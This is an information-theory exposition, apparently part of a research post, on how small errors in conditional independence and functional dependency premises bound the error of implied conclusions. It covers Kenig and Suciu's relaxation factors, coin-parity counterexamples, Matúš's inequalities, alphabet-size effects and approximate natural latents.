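Two kinds of database constraint translate into statements about information. A functional dependency Z → X means that Z determines X, as when all rows with the same postcode have the same town. Its error is H(X|Z). A multivalued dependency corresponds to a saturated independence statement. In a table of courses, teachers and textbooks, it might require every teacher of a course to appear with every textbook for that course. If all rows are equally likely, teacher and textbook are then independent given the course.

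Kenig and Suciu study what follows from premises of these two kinds. Suppose there are three variables, with X ⊥ Y | Z and Y → X. Then Z → X, because Y determines X but adds nothing to what Z already reveals about it. The approximate version is

H(X|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + H(X|YZ) ≤ I(X;Y|Z) + H(X|Y).

The factor is 1 here, and it is 1 for any number of variables if the conclusion is Z → x for a single variable x. The proof begins by making every premise saturated. Let W be all the variables other than X and Y. Then H(Y|X) = I(Y;W|X) + H(Y|XW), so two saturated premises can replace X → Y without changing the total error.

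Next, imagine a table with two equally likely rows that agree on the variables in Z and differ on all the others. In this table H(x|Z) is one bit, so some premise A ⊥ B | C must fail too. That happens only if C lies inside Z while A and B each contain something outside it. Since x is not in Z, it must be in A or B. If it is in both, this one premise is enough to bound H(x|Z). Otherwise, say that x is in A, and choose a variable u that is in B but not in Z. By the chain rule,

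H(x|Z) = I(x;u|Z) + H(x|uZ).

The chain rule also splits the premise into two parts. One bounds I(x;u|Z). The other, together with the remaining premises, still implies uZ → x, so we can repeat the argument with uZ in place of Z. Each round adds a variable to Z, so the process ends, and no part of a premise is counted twice.

Kenig later proved that the factor is also 1 for conclusions of the form x ⊥ B | C, where x is a single variable and B may contain any number of variables. This holds if every premise is either a saturated statement or a functional dependency, or if every premise is a marginal statement. When both sides of the conclusion contain several variables, the best general bound so far grows with n.

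Kenig and Suciu state their theorem for Z → X with any number of variables in X, but this is too strong. A counterexample needs only four coins, p, q, r and s. Toss three of them fairly and place the fourth so that the number of heads is even. The premises are:

- pq ⊥ rs
- pr ⊥ qs
- any three of the coins determine the fourth (four functional dependencies)

If all of these premises held exactly, every coin would be constant. The other three coins determine p. By the first premise, r and s give no further information about p once q is known, so q alone would determine p. But p and q are independent by the second premise, so p could not vary. The same reasoning applies to each of the other coins.

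In the actual tosses, the two independence premises are each off by one bit and the functional dependencies hold exactly. The premise errors add up to two bits, but the four coins have a joint entropy of three bits, so the factor is at least 1.5. The factor also grows with n. With 1,024 coins, we can use ten independence premises, one for each binary digit of the coins' numbers, where each premise splits the coins into two halves by that digit. The ten errors add up to 10 bits and the joint entropy is 1,023 bits, so the factor is at least 102.

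The published proof has an error where it divides the premises among the variables in X. The divided premises no longer mention every variable in the system, but the argument for a single variable, which the proof then applies, requires them to. Kenig's later paper gives a weaker bound for this case, with the number of variables in X as the factor.

### Information as area

The remaining result relies on Yeung's I-measure, which treats information as area. Each variable becomes a region whose area is its entropy. The joint entropy of several variables is the area of the union of their regions, and the mutual information of two variables is the area of their overlap. Conditioning on C removes C's region, so I(A;B|C) is the area of the overlap of A and B that lies outside C. The n regions divide the picture into 2ⁿ − 1 pieces, called atoms, and the entropies determine the area of each one.

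If an implication holds exactly, the regions of the premises must cover the region of the conclusion. If they left out an atom of that region, the implication would fail for a table with two equally likely rows that differ in exactly the variables whose regions contain that atom. In this table, that atom has an area of one bit and every other atom has an area of zero, so the premises hold but the conclusion doesn't.

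Suppose no atom has a negative area. A region's area then cannot exceed the total area of the regions that cover it, so the conclusion's error is at most the sum of the premise errors. The factor is 1 for any number of variables.

Kenig and Suciu apply this to shopping baskets, where the atoms are counts of baskets and so can't be negative. Suppose every basket with apples should also contain cheese and at least one of bread and dates, and every basket with cheese should contain dates. Then every basket with apples and bread should contain dates. A basket with apples and bread but no dates breaks the second rule if it contains cheese and the first if it doesn't. So if three baskets break the first rule and five break the second, at most eight break the third.

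With entropy, some areas can be negative. For the matching coins, where Z records whether X and Y match, I(X;Y) is zero but I(X;Y|Z) is one bit. The overlap of X and Y therefore has a total area of 0, and the part of it outside Z has an area of 1, so the central atom, where all three regions meet, has an area of −1.

The covering argument fails when an atom is negative. Consider the inference from X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Z to X ⊥ YZ. The premises' regions exactly cover the conclusion's region, so the factor would be 1 if no atom were negative. For the coins, however, both premises hold and the conclusion is off by one bit. Each premise's region consists of an atom with area 1 and the central atom, with area −1, so its total area is zero. Adding the premises counts the central atom twice, but the conclusion's region contains it only once and so has area 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

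### Premises that do not overlap

Double counting cannot occur if the premises' regions do not overlap. Kenig and Suciu call two statements X ⊥ Y | Z and A ⊥ B | C disjoint if X or Y lies inside C, or if A or B lies inside Z. For example, if X lies inside C, the first statement's region is inside C's region and the second statement's region is outside it, so the two share no atoms.

They prove that the factor is 1 if the premises are saturated and every pair of them is disjoint, and the conclusion is saturated too. For example, let A, B, C and D be four blocks that together contain all the variables. The premises are B ⊥ CD | A and C ⊥ AD | B, and the conclusion is C ⊥ BD | A. The premises are disjoint because B is one side of the first and the condition of the second. The chain rule gives

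I(B;CD|A) + I(C;AD|B) = I(C;BD|A) + I(B;D|AC) + I(A;C|B).

The left side is the sum of the premise errors. The right side is the conclusion's error plus two nonnegative terms, so the factor is 1 for blocks of any size.

The general proof has the same structure. The premises cover the conclusion without overlapping, so the conclusion's area is the sum of the pieces that lie inside each premise. The rest of each premise may include negative atoms, but its total area cannot be negative, because all the statements are saturated and the rest is therefore a sum of conditional mutual informations. The two independence premises about the four coins are not disjoint, because neither has any condition.

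### When the sum itself grows

Even with a factor of 1, the conclusion's error can grow with n if the sum of the premise errors does. Suppose a file contains a list of coin tosses, and each new version copies the old list and adds one toss of a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. Each premise, that one version determines the next, is off by 0.081 bits. After a thousand updates, the conclusion that the first version determines the last is off by 81 bits, which equals the sum of the premise errors and is therefore the most that a factor of 1 allows.

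The bound can also exceed the largest possible error. If each version is a single bit, copied from the one before with a 1% chance of a mistake, each premise error is again 0.081 bits, and the bound, which is their sum, passes one bit at the thirteenth copy. From then on the bound is useless, because a single bit never has more than one bit of uncertainty.

In Kenig's family of exact cases, the sum of the premise errors equals the information that X₂, …, Xₙ together carry about X₁. This information cannot exceed the entropy of X₁. If X₁ is a single bit, a million premises have a total error of at most one bit, so their average error is at most a millionth of a bit.

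## For which implications does the bound grow with the number of variables?

Adding variables can raise the bound on a conclusion's error in two ways. There may be more premise errors to add up, as happens when there is one independence premise for each variable, or the factor that multiplies their sum may have to increase.

### One premise for each variable

Suppose that each of n variables shares at most ε bits with all the others together. If X₋ᵢ stands for all the variables except Xᵢ, the premises are I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε. The joint independence rule gives nε as a bound on the total correlation. We can improve on this slightly by adding the variables one at a time:

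total correlation = I(X₂;X₁) + I(X₃;X₁X₂) + … + I(Xₙ;X₁…Xₙ₋₁).

Each term is the mutual information between a variable and those before it, which is at most its mutual information with all the others. There are n − 1 terms, so the total correlation is at most (n − 1)ε.

This bound cannot be lowered. Let all n variables be copies of one bit with entropy ε, like the fire alarms wired to one switch. Each copy shares ε bits with the rest, so every premise error is exactly ε. The separate entropies add up to nε and the joint entropy is ε, so the total correlation is (n − 1)ε.

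A program that tests each variable against all the others therefore needs a threshold that shrinks as n grows. It must keep each premise error to at most about 0.00001 bits to guarantee a total correlation of at most 0.01 bits among a thousand variables. The same derivation works conditional on a latent variable Λ. If each observable shares at most ε bits with the others given Λ, the mediation error is at most (n − 1)ε.

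The bound does not grow this way when measured against the sum of the premise errors. The derivation doesn't use the premise for X₁, and any variable can come first, so we can leave out the premise with the largest error. The remaining errors add up to at most 1 − 1/n of the total. The copied-bit example also reaches this limit, so the best factor is exactly 1 − 1/n.

A single independence between two blocks of variables behaves in much the same way. If A and B are the blocks, adding the members of the smaller one at a time gives

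I(A;B) ≤ min(|A|,|B|) · ε,

where |A| is the number of variables in A. For example, suppose two clerks each keep a ledger of the same 500 fair coin tosses. Each of the 1,000 entries shares one bit with the others, namely its copy in the other ledger. The two ledgers share 500 bits, which is n/2 times the largest premise error but only half the sum.

### Splitting the conclusion

For other premises, the best general bounds grow with n even when measured against the sum. The first such bound came from splitting the conclusion into statements about single variables. With two variables on each side, the chain rule gives

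I(a₁a₂;b₁b₂|C) = I(a₁;b₁|C) + I(a₁;b₂|b₁C) + I(a₂;b₁|a₁C) + I(a₂;b₂|a₁b₁C).

In general there is one term for each pair of a variable from A and a variable from B, so there are |A| · |B| terms. If the premises imply the conclusion exactly, they also imply that each term is zero, because the terms are nonnegative and add up to zero.

Kenig and Suciu showed that if the premises are saturated statements or functional dependencies, each of these terms is at most the sum of the premise errors. The error of the conclusion is therefore at most |A| · |B| times that sum. This product is largest when A and B each contain half the variables, which gives their bound of n²/4.

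This method may count the same premise error once for every term, much as the circular proof counted its premise twice. Kenig reduced the repetition by splitting only the smaller side of the conclusion. If A has the variables a₁, …, aₘ, then

I(A;B|C) = I(a₁;B|C) + I(a₂;B|a₁C) + … + I(aₘ;B|a₁…aₘ₋₁C).

There are now m terms, each with a single variable on one side and the whole block B on the other. Such a term also has a factor of 1, so the bound becomes min(|A|,|B|), which is at most n/2 if A and B share no variables. For a conclusion with three variables on one side and 900 on the other, the factor falls from 2,700 to 3. With 500 on each side, it falls from 250,000 to 500.

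The hard part is showing that I(a;B|C) has a factor of 1 however large B is. Kenig's proof works like the earlier one for a functional dependency with a single variable on the right. The two-row table, now with rows that agree only on C, again yields a premise X ⊥ Y | Z where Z is inside C and X and Y each contain a variable outside C. The premise is saturated, so a must be in X or Y, say X. There are two cases.

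- If Y contains a part B′ of B, the chain rule splits the conclusion into I(a;B′|C) and I(a;B″|B′C), where B″ is the rest of B. It also splits the premise. One piece bounds the first term, and a separate piece, which is still saturated, remains available for the second.
- If Y contains nothing from B, let Y′ be the part of Y outside C. Then I(a;B|C) is at most I(a;Y′|C) + I(a;B|Y′C). The premise bounds the first term. The second doesn't need it, because all of Y is now in the condition.

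Either way, the condition gains at least one variable, and the proof repeats the step as before.

This argument requires a to be a single variable, because a block could have members on both sides of the same premise, which the two cases don't cover. Kenig therefore treats the members of A separately, starting again with the full set of premises for each one.

### Saturated premises need a growing factor

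A factor of 1 is not always enough for saturated premises and functional dependencies, a question Kenig and Suciu left open. The four coins p, q, r and s, which always show an even number of heads, already gave a factor of 1.5 for a functional dependency. Giving each clerk a ledger of these coins turns that example into one about independence, in which every premise is a saturated independence statement.

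Let p₁ be the first clerk's record of p and p₂ the second's, and write P for the two records together. Define Q, R and S in the same way for the other coins. The premises are:

- PQ ⊥ RS
- PR ⊥ QS
- p₁ ⊥ p₂ | QRS, and the corresponding statement for each of the other three coins

The conclusion is that the two ledgers are independent, p₁q₁r₁s₁ ⊥ p₂q₂r₂s₂.

Suppose first that the premises hold exactly. The first two imply that the pairs P, Q, R and S are all independent of each other. Knowing Q, R and S then doesn't change the distribution of P, so p₁ ⊥ p₂ holds without conditioning on them, and the same goes for the other coins. Nothing then connects the ledgers, so the conclusion follows.

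Now suppose that both clerks record the coins accurately. The first two premises each have an error of one bit, for a total of two bits. The other four hold exactly, because any three coins determine the fourth, so its two records have no mutual information once those three are known. The ledgers are identical and have an entropy of three bits, so the conclusion has an error of three bits. The factor for these eight variables is therefore at least 1.5, while Kenig's upper bound is 4.

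With more coins the factor grows, as it did for functional dependencies. The ledgers of 1,024 coins contain 2,048 records, and the ten halving premises used earlier again force a factor of at least 102. Kenig's bound for them is 1,024. Whenever n/2 is a power of two, the same construction gives

λ ≥ (n/2 − 1) / log₂(n/2).

So no constant factor works for all saturated premises. Kenig's bound of n/2 exceeds this lower bound by a factor of only about log₂(n/2), which is ten for the 2,048 records. The logarithm comes from repeatedly halving the variables, since separating N coins from each other takes log₂ N such splits.

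### Marginal premises

If every premise is a marginal statement, a conclusion with a single variable on one side again has a factor of 1. Splitting the smaller side then gives the same bound as before, min(|A|,|B|), which is at most n/2. Here too, Kenig's result replaced an earlier bound of n²/4.

A typical inference of this kind starts from X ⊥ Y and XY ⊥ Z and concludes X ⊥ YZ. Its factor is 1, because

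I(X;YZ) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) ≤ I(X;Y) + I(XY;Z).

The second premise mentions every variable in the conclusion, and Kenig proves that at least one premise always has to. The proof again uses an even number of heads. Every variable is a fair coin toss except one of the conclusion's variables, which is set so that the number of heads among the conclusion's variables is even. Any premise that leaves out at least one of the conclusion's variables then holds exactly, because the remaining coins are independent, but the conclusion is off by one bit. Tests on pairs of variables, however many there are, therefore cannot establish that two blocks of fifty variables are independent, because at least one premise has to involve all hundred.

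The ledgers do not give a lower bound here, because four of their premises are conditional. Without the conditions, p₁ ⊥ p₂ and the three similar statements would each have an error of one bit. The premise errors would then total six bits, twice the error of the conclusion.

Kenig's bound is also too high in at least one small case with two variables on each side. Take pq ⊥ rs and pr ⊥ qs as the premises and ps ⊥ qr as the conclusion, for any four variables. The bound gives a factor of 2. But four Shannon inequalities,

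H(pq) + H(pr) ≥ H(pqr) + H(p)

H(rs) + H(qs) ≥ H(qrs) + H(s)

H(pqr) + H(qrs) ≥ H(pqrs) + H(qr)

H(p) + H(s) ≥ H(ps),

add up to

I(ps;qr) ≤ I(pq;rs) + I(pr;qs).

The true factor is 1. It can't be lower, because if p and q are copies of the same fair coin flip and the other two variables are constant, both sides equal one bit. For marginal premises in general, these results show only that the factor is between 1 and n/2.

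### Every implication provable from Shannon inequalities

Every implication that holds for all polymatroids has a finite factor, and these implications form the widest class for which this is true. Kenig and Suciu derive an upper limit of (2ⁿ)! on the factor for n variables by counting the terms in a determinant.

A proof from Shannon inequalities consists of a coefficient for each basic inequality and a coefficient λ for the premises. The entropy of every set of variables has to cancel, which gives one linear equation for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. Cramer's rule expresses λ as one determinant divided by another. All the entries are integers, so the denominator is a non-zero integer and dividing by it can't increase the result. The numerator has entries of 0, 1 and −1 and at most 2ⁿ − 1 rows, so it is a sum of at most (2ⁿ − 1)! products, none larger than 1.

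This count ignores the fact that nearly all the entries are zero. A conditional mutual information involves at most four entropies, so each column has at most four non-zero entries and a length of at most 2. By Hadamard's inequality, a determinant is never larger than the product of the lengths of its columns. Therefore

λ ≤ 2^(2ⁿ − 1).

This reduces the limit from about 21 trillion to 32,768 for four variables, and from a number with 2,640 digits to one with 308 digits for ten.

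In the other direction, Kenig and Suciu at first conjectured that a factor of 1 was enough for the whole class. They gave up the conjecture when they came across an inequality of Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger:

H(Z) ≤ 3H(Z|A) + 2H(Z|B) + I(A;E) + I(C;D|E) + I(A;B|D) + I(A;B|C).

If all six premise errors on the right are zero, Z is constant. The coefficients 3 and 2 are the smallest that work for all polymatroids, so the factor for this implication is 3.

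In this inequality A and B both nearly determine Z, as two observables would if Z were a redundant latent. C and D each mediate between A and B. The bound used earlier for the coin of unknown bias applies here as well:

H(Z|C) ≤ I(A;B|C) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B).

The same bound holds with D in place of C. So C and D both nearly determine Z, and E mediates between them. Using the bound a third time gives

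H(Z|E) ≤ I(C;D|E) + H(Z|C) + H(Z|D).

So far, H(Z|A) and H(Z|B) have each appeared twice, once through C and once through D. The last step adds I(Z;E), the information that E gives about Z. This is at most I(A;E) + H(Z|A), so H(Z|A) appears a third time.

Each further layer of mediators can double the error. Start with Z and a variable A₀, then add k layers of two variables each, from A₁ and B₁ up to Aₖ and Bₖ. The premises are:

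- A₀ determines Z
- Z ⊥ A₀ | A₁ and Z ⊥ A₀ | B₁
- Aᵢ ⊥ Bᵢ | Aᵢ₊₁ and Aᵢ ⊥ Bᵢ | Bᵢ₊₁, for each i from 1 to k − 1
- Aₖ ⊥ Bₖ

The conclusion is again that Z is constant. Suppose only the first premise fails, by one bit. Then A₁ and B₁ each determine Z to within one bit, A₂ and B₂ to within two, A₃ and B₃ to within four, and so on. After the last layer, the bound on H(Z) is 2ᵏ bits. The other premises have coefficients of at most 2ᵏ in the full inequality, so the factor is at most 2ᵏ.

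A polymatroid built in layers reaches this value. At the start, Z and A₀ each have entropy 1, and the pair has entropy 2. At each step, all existing variables have the same entropy, s, and adding a layer defines the new entropies as follows.

- A non-empty set of old variables gets its old entropy plus s.
- A new variable, alone or with any old variables, gets the old variables' former entropy plus 2s.
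- Any set that contains both new variables gets 4s.

After one layer, for example, each variable has entropy 2. The pair A₁B₁ has entropy 4, every other pair has entropy 3, and every set of three or more variables has entropy 4.

These numbers satisfy all the Shannon inequalities, and each layer doubles the entropy of Z. Given either new variable, the old ones have the same entropies as before. The top pair of the old layers was independent, so it is now independent given each new variable, as the premises require. The added s cancels in the earlier premises, and H(Z|A₀) stays at 1. After k layers, the premise errors add up to one bit and H(Z) is 2ᵏ bits.

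The system has n = 2k + 2 variables, so the factor is exactly 2^(n/2 − 1). The factor is 4 for six variables, the number in the inequality of Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger, and 512 for twenty. A proof by Shannon inequalities may therefore need a factor that grows exponentially with n.

Real distributions may need a smaller factor. Even the entropies after one layer violate an inequality that Zhang and Yeung proved for all distributions in 1998, so no actual variables have them. Conditioning on a variable in the top layer gives back the entropies of the layers below, so no actual variables have the entropies of the larger systems either. But the factor still has to grow for real distributions, because the example of coins with an even number of heads is a real distribution. With sixteen coins, four independence premises and the functional dependencies, the factor must be at least 3.75.

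The table compares the bounds for n variables. The bounds in the first row are relative to the largest premise error, and the rest are relative to the sum of the premise errors.

| Premises | Conclusion | Upper bound | Lower bound | Do they meet? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each variable is independent of all the others (largest error) | All variables are independent | n − 1 | n − 1 | Yes |
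| Each variable is independent of all the others (sum of errors) | All variables are independent | 1 − 1/n | 1 − 1/n | Yes |
| Recursive basis of a Bayes net | Any independence in its graph | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Saturated statements and functional dependencies, or marginal statements | A single variable is independent of a block | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Saturated statements and functional dependencies | Two separate blocks are independent | n/2 | (n/2 − 1)/log₂(n/2), if n/2 is a power of two | No |
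| Marginal statements | Two separate blocks are independent | n/2 | 1 | No |
| Any statements, if the implication holds for all polymatroids | Any statement | (2ⁿ)! by counting terms, 2^(2ⁿ − 1) by column lengths | 3 from the six-variable inequality, 2^(n/2 − 1) from layers, for even n | No |

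## When does the size of the alphabet matter?

None of the factors found so far depends on the alphabet size k. The unknowns in the linear program that finds them are entropies, and Shannon inequalities hold for alphabets of any size. The (2ⁿ)! limit also depends only on n. Larger alphabets allow larger errors, but the errors of the premises and the conclusion grow together. For example, recording r independent copies of a system raises each alphabet size from k to kʳ and multiplies every error by r, so the ratio of the conclusion's error to the premises' error stays the same.

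The alphabet size can matter when Shannon inequalities are not enough to prove an implication. It also matters when we convert an error from a probability to bits.

### An implication with no finite factor

Kenig and Suciu adapt an example from Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*. It has four variables and four premises:

- A ⊥ B
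- C ⊥ D | A
- C ⊥ D | B
- B ⊥ C | D

The conclusion is C ⊥ D.

The proof starts from the last two premises, that C is independent of B given D and of D given B. By a lemma that Kaced and Romashchenko use for a similar implication, there is then a variable W, determined by B and also by D, such that C is independent of both given W. The other two premises are A ⊥ B, which implies A ⊥ W, and C ⊥ D | A, which implies C ⊥ W | A. Contraction then gives W ⊥ AC, so C is independent of W. Since C is also independent of D given W, C and D are independent.

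To see what happens when the premises are slightly false, take four binary variables and a small probability p:

| A | B | C | D | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 − p |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 − p |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | p |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | p |

The first three premises hold exactly. A and B are independent, and once we know either of them, C or D has only one possible value.

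The fourth premise very nearly holds, with an error I(B;C|D) of about 2p²/ln 2, or 2.9p² bits. When D = 0, B = 1 and C = 1 each have probability about 2p and never occur together. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability only about 4p², so B and C are very close to independent.

The error in the conclusion, I(C;D), is much larger, at about p bits. C = 1 is rare, but D = 1 happens almost half the time. If C and D were independent, both would equal 1 with probability about p/2, but this never happens.

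| p | Sum of premise errors (bits) | Conclusion's error (bits) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.079 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.00029 | 0.0098 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000029 | 0.0010 | 346 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000000029 | 0.00010 | 3,465 |

The ratio grows without limit as p shrinks, so no finite λ works, even for binary variables.

The proof breaks down when p is positive because B and D no longer both determine W, the bit they share when p is zero and they are always equal. The last row then has B = 1 and D = 0, so any variable that both B and D determine must have the same value in every row. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 post, gives a simpler example of this effect, in which Y copies a fair bit X 99% of the time and is a fresh coin toss otherwise. X and Y still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but any variable that each of them determines with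 certainty has zero entropy. Without the noise, the largest such variable has an entropy of one bit.

Shannon inequalities cannot prove this implication, because if they could, it would have a finite factor. The one-layer polymatroid from the previous section confirms this. If A and B are the pair with entropy 4, all four premises hold, but I(C;D) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

### The square-root bound

The implication follows instead from an infinite family of inequalities that the information theorist František Matúš proved in 2007. They have five variables, and setting two of them equal gives, for every t = 1, 2, 3, …,

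I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + (t+3)/2 · I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + (t+1)/2 · I(B;C|D) + (1/t) · I(B;D|C).

Kenig and Suciu print the coefficient of I(B;C|D) as (t−1)/2, which is too small. With t = 1, their version would give a factor of 2 for the same implication with C and D swapped.

All the terms on the right are premise errors except the last, I(B;D|C), which can be large even when every premise holds. Increasing t shrinks this term but raises the coefficients of two of the premise errors. If all the premises hold exactly, we can make t as large as we like, and the conclusion follows.

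If the premise errors add up to δ, there is a best value of t. Write H for I(B;D|C). No coefficient of a premise is larger than (t+3)/2, so

I(C;D) ≤ (t+3)/2 · δ + H/t.

The right side is smallest when t is close to √(2H/δ). Rounding that up to a whole number gives

I(C;D) ≤ √(2δH) + 2δ.

For δ = 0.0001 and H = 1 bit, the best t is 141 and the bound is about 0.014 bits, over 140 times the sum of the premise errors. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001 bits, that sum would have to be at most about 0.0000005 bits.

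The square root is unavoidable. In the binary example, premise errors of 0.0001 bits correspond to p = 0.0059 and produce an error of 0.0058 bits in the conclusion. For small p, the bound is always about 2.4 times the true error.

This bound does depend on the alphabet size. H is at most the entropy of B or of D, so it can be as large as log₂ k, and the bound becomes roughly √(2δ log₂ k). With k = 1,000,000 values per variable and δ = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.063 bits.

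The true error can grow in the same way. With 20 independent copies of the binary example, each of the four variables is a string of 20 bits with about a million possible values. Reducing p to 0.0013 keeps the sum of the premise errors at 0.0001 bits, but the conclusion's error rises from 0.0058 to 0.026 bits. It grows in proportion to the square root of the number of copies, as in the bound. So no bound in terms of δ alone is possible here, even though the number of variables is always four.

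### Relaxation with an error term

Kenig and Suciu prove that many other exact implications have a similar family of inequalities. For every ε > 0 there is a finite λ such that

error(τ) ≤ λ · (error(σ₁) + … + error(σₘ)) + ε · h(Ω),

where h(Ω) is the joint entropy of all the variables. The factor is finite again, but the bound has an extra term. A smaller ε reduces that term and may require a larger λ.

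They illustrate the need for the extra term with three numbers x, y and z, where x and z are non-negative and y² ≤ xz. If x is zero, y must be zero. But no λ guarantees that y ≤ λx, because z can be arbitrarily large. What does hold, for every ε > 0, is

y ≤ x/ε + εz/4.

Here x corresponds to the premise errors, y to the conclusion's error and z to the joint entropy. Choosing the best ε gives y ≤ √(xz), a square-root bound like the one from Matúš's inequalities.

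For polymatroids no extra term is needed, because their cone has finitely many edges and the largest ratio on any edge is finite. The entropies of actual distributions, together with their limits, also form a cone, but Matúš showed that no finite list of linear inequalities describes it for four or more variables. The ratio can therefore keep growing from one inequality to the next.

The extra term can depend on both n and k, since h(Ω) can be as large as n log₂ k. For a thousand variables with a million values each, this upper limit is nearly 20,000 bits. Keeping the extra term below 0.01 bits then requires an ε of about half a millionth. The theorem doesn't give the size of λ needed for a given ε, which differs greatly between implications.

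Kaced and Romashchenko have a geometric example that makes this clear. Let the coordinates of points be whole numbers modulo a prime q. Pick a random line C that isn't vertical, then two random points A and B on it, which may coincide. Finally, pick a random parabola D that meets the line at exactly those points, or touches it there if they coincide. The premises are:

- A ⊥ B, also given C and given D
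- C ⊥ D | A and C ⊥ D | B
- A and B together determine C

The conclusion is C ⊥ D. Four of the six premises hold exactly. The other two, that A and B are independent and that they determine the line, fail only because the points coincide with probability 1/q. Each has an error of (log₂ q)/q bits. But the line and the parabola have 1 − 1/q bits of mutual information, because a given parabola meets only about half of all lines. With q = 1,000,003, the premise errors add up to 0.00004 bits, while the conclusion has an error of almost exactly one bit.

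This cannot happen with a fixed alphabet. If the premise errors went to zero while the conclusion's error stayed at one bit, some of the distributions would converge to one in which the premises held exactly and the conclusion did not. If the alphabet keeps growing, the distributions need not converge to anything, so this argument does not apply.

For the line and the parabola, h(Ω) is about 100 bits, so with ε = 0.005 the extra term accounts for half of the conclusion's error. The premises must account for the other half, which requires λ to be more than 12,000. For the earlier four-variable implication, Matúš's inequalities give a λ of 102 with the same ε.

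The only condition in Kenig and Suciu's theorem is that the exact implication must also hold for limits of entropies. Suciu (2024) explains in *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems* why this kind of condition is necessary. Kaced and Romashchenko studied a rule by which A ⊥ B and A ⊥ B | C together imply I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B). The rule holds for every distribution but fails for some limits of entropies. A linear inequality that holds for all distributions also holds for limits of their entropies. If the rule had a version with an arbitrarily small extra term, we could let that term go to zero and prove the rule for limits too, which is impossible.

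### The intersection rule

For the intersection rule, even adding a small multiple of h(Ω) doesn't help. Kenig proves that the rule has no finite factor, even when every combination of values has positive probability, by using three bits that almost always agree, like the three records of one coin toss. If each of the six combinations in which they disagree has a probability of 0.00001, the premises A ⊥ B | C and A ⊥ C | B are each off by 0.00026 bits, while the conclusion A ⊥ BC is off by 0.9996 bits. As disagreements become rarer, the premise errors vanish and the conclusion's error approaches one bit. Since h(Ω) also stays close to one bit, a small multiple of it cannot cover the conclusion's error.

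Positive probabilities can still be arbitrarily close to zero. If every combination of values had at least some fixed positive probability, small errors in the premises would guarantee a small error in the conclusion. But three variables with k values each have k³ combinations, so the minimum probability can't be more than 1/k³.

### From probabilities to bits

Alphabet size also matters when researchers start from an error rate. If someone who sees X guesses Y wrongly with probability δ, Fano's inequality limits H(Y|X) to h(δ) + δ log₂(k − 1). The first term is the average number of bits needed to record whether a guess is right. The second term covers the fraction δ of guesses that are wrong, each of which needs at most log₂(k − 1) more bits to record which of the other k − 1 values is the true one.

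The logarithm of the alphabet's size grows slowly, so a large alphabet often makes little difference. H(Y|X) is guaranteed to be at most 0.01 bits if guesses of Y from X are wrong no more than 0.086% of the time when Y has two values, or 0.03% when it has a million. But if Y is a string of a million bits, the limit is about one wrong guess in a hundred million.

Fano's bound is exact only if all the wrong values are equally likely. If a thermometer is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are always a single step up or down, correcting it takes at most 0.091 bits, however finely the scale is divided.

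The same inequality limits how much entropy can change between two similar distributions. Suppose P and Q are distributions over k values, and no event's probability differs between them by more than T. We can then draw X from P and Y from Q jointly, so that they differ with probability at most T. For T up to one half, Fano's inequality gives

H(X) ≤ H(Y) + H(X|Y) ≤ H(Y) + h(T) + T log₂(k − 1).

Swapping X and Y gives the bound in the other direction.

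There are kⁿ possible combinations of values for n variables, so the last term can grow to about T · n · log₂ k. Total correlation can change by a similar amount. The thousand fire alarms wired to one switch ring on one day in a thousand. On all other days they match alarms that never ring, yet their total correlation is 11.4 bits instead of zero. If all the alarms instead displayed the same code on that one day, chosen at random from a million, the total correlation would be about 31 bits.

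Pinsker's inequality converts an error in bits to a difference in probabilities. The bound doesn't depend on the alphabet size k, but it is proportional to the square root of the error. Converting back to bits can then give a much larger error, which grows with k. For example, a KL divergence of 0.01 bits allows a difference in probabilities of up to 0.059, which in turn allows an entropy to change by up to 0.32 bits if k is 2, and 1.5 bits if k is a million. A proof that works in bits throughout avoids both the square root and the dependence on k.

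Some errors that vanish for a finite alphabet do not vanish for an infinite one. Suppose two observers see noisy versions of the same thing, and we want a latent with no mediation error. If each sees one bit and the bits disagree 1% of the time, we can use the first observer's bit as the latent. The second observer's uncertainty about the latent is then 0.08 bits, and it goes to zero as the noise does.

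*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a 2026 post, works out the case of two correlated Gaussian variables, which have a continuous range of values. It measures redundancy error as the information that one variable still gives about the latent once the other is known. With no mediation error, the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least half of log₂(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation. This lower bound is 0.496 bits at ρ = 0.99 and approaches half a bit as the noise vanishes, but it drops to zero when the two variables are identical.

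### Tiny mixtures

The theorems of Wentworth and Lorell assume that both modellers make exactly the same predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, shows that if the predictions are only approximately the same, the modellers' latents can be completely different.

In the example, the two observables X₁ and X₂ are the input and output of a channel that carries a million bits. The first modeller is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, so that X₂ is a copy of X₁. The second is almost certain that it is broken, so that X₂ is random and independent of X₁. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a million billion.

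For the first modeller, X₁ is nearly a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and X₂ determines it except when the channel is broken. A broken channel has probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and adds a million bits of uncertainty, so the redundancy error is about a billionth of a bit. For the second modeller, a constant serves as the latent. Each observable determines it, and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit.

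So both latents are natural to within a billionth of a bit, but one contains a million bits of information about the observables and the other contains none. The KL divergence between the two modellers' distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence are enough to move one modeller to the other's level of confidence.

The example needs a very large alphabet. If the channel carried a single bit, the latents could differ by at most one bit. If it carries b bits and each modeller gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻ʷ, both latents have errors of about b · 2⁻ʷ bits, the divergence is about w bits, and the latents differ by b bits. With b = 2^(w/2), the errors shrink exponentially as w grows, while the difference between the latents grows exponentially. So no bound on this difference that depends only on the errors and the divergence can work.

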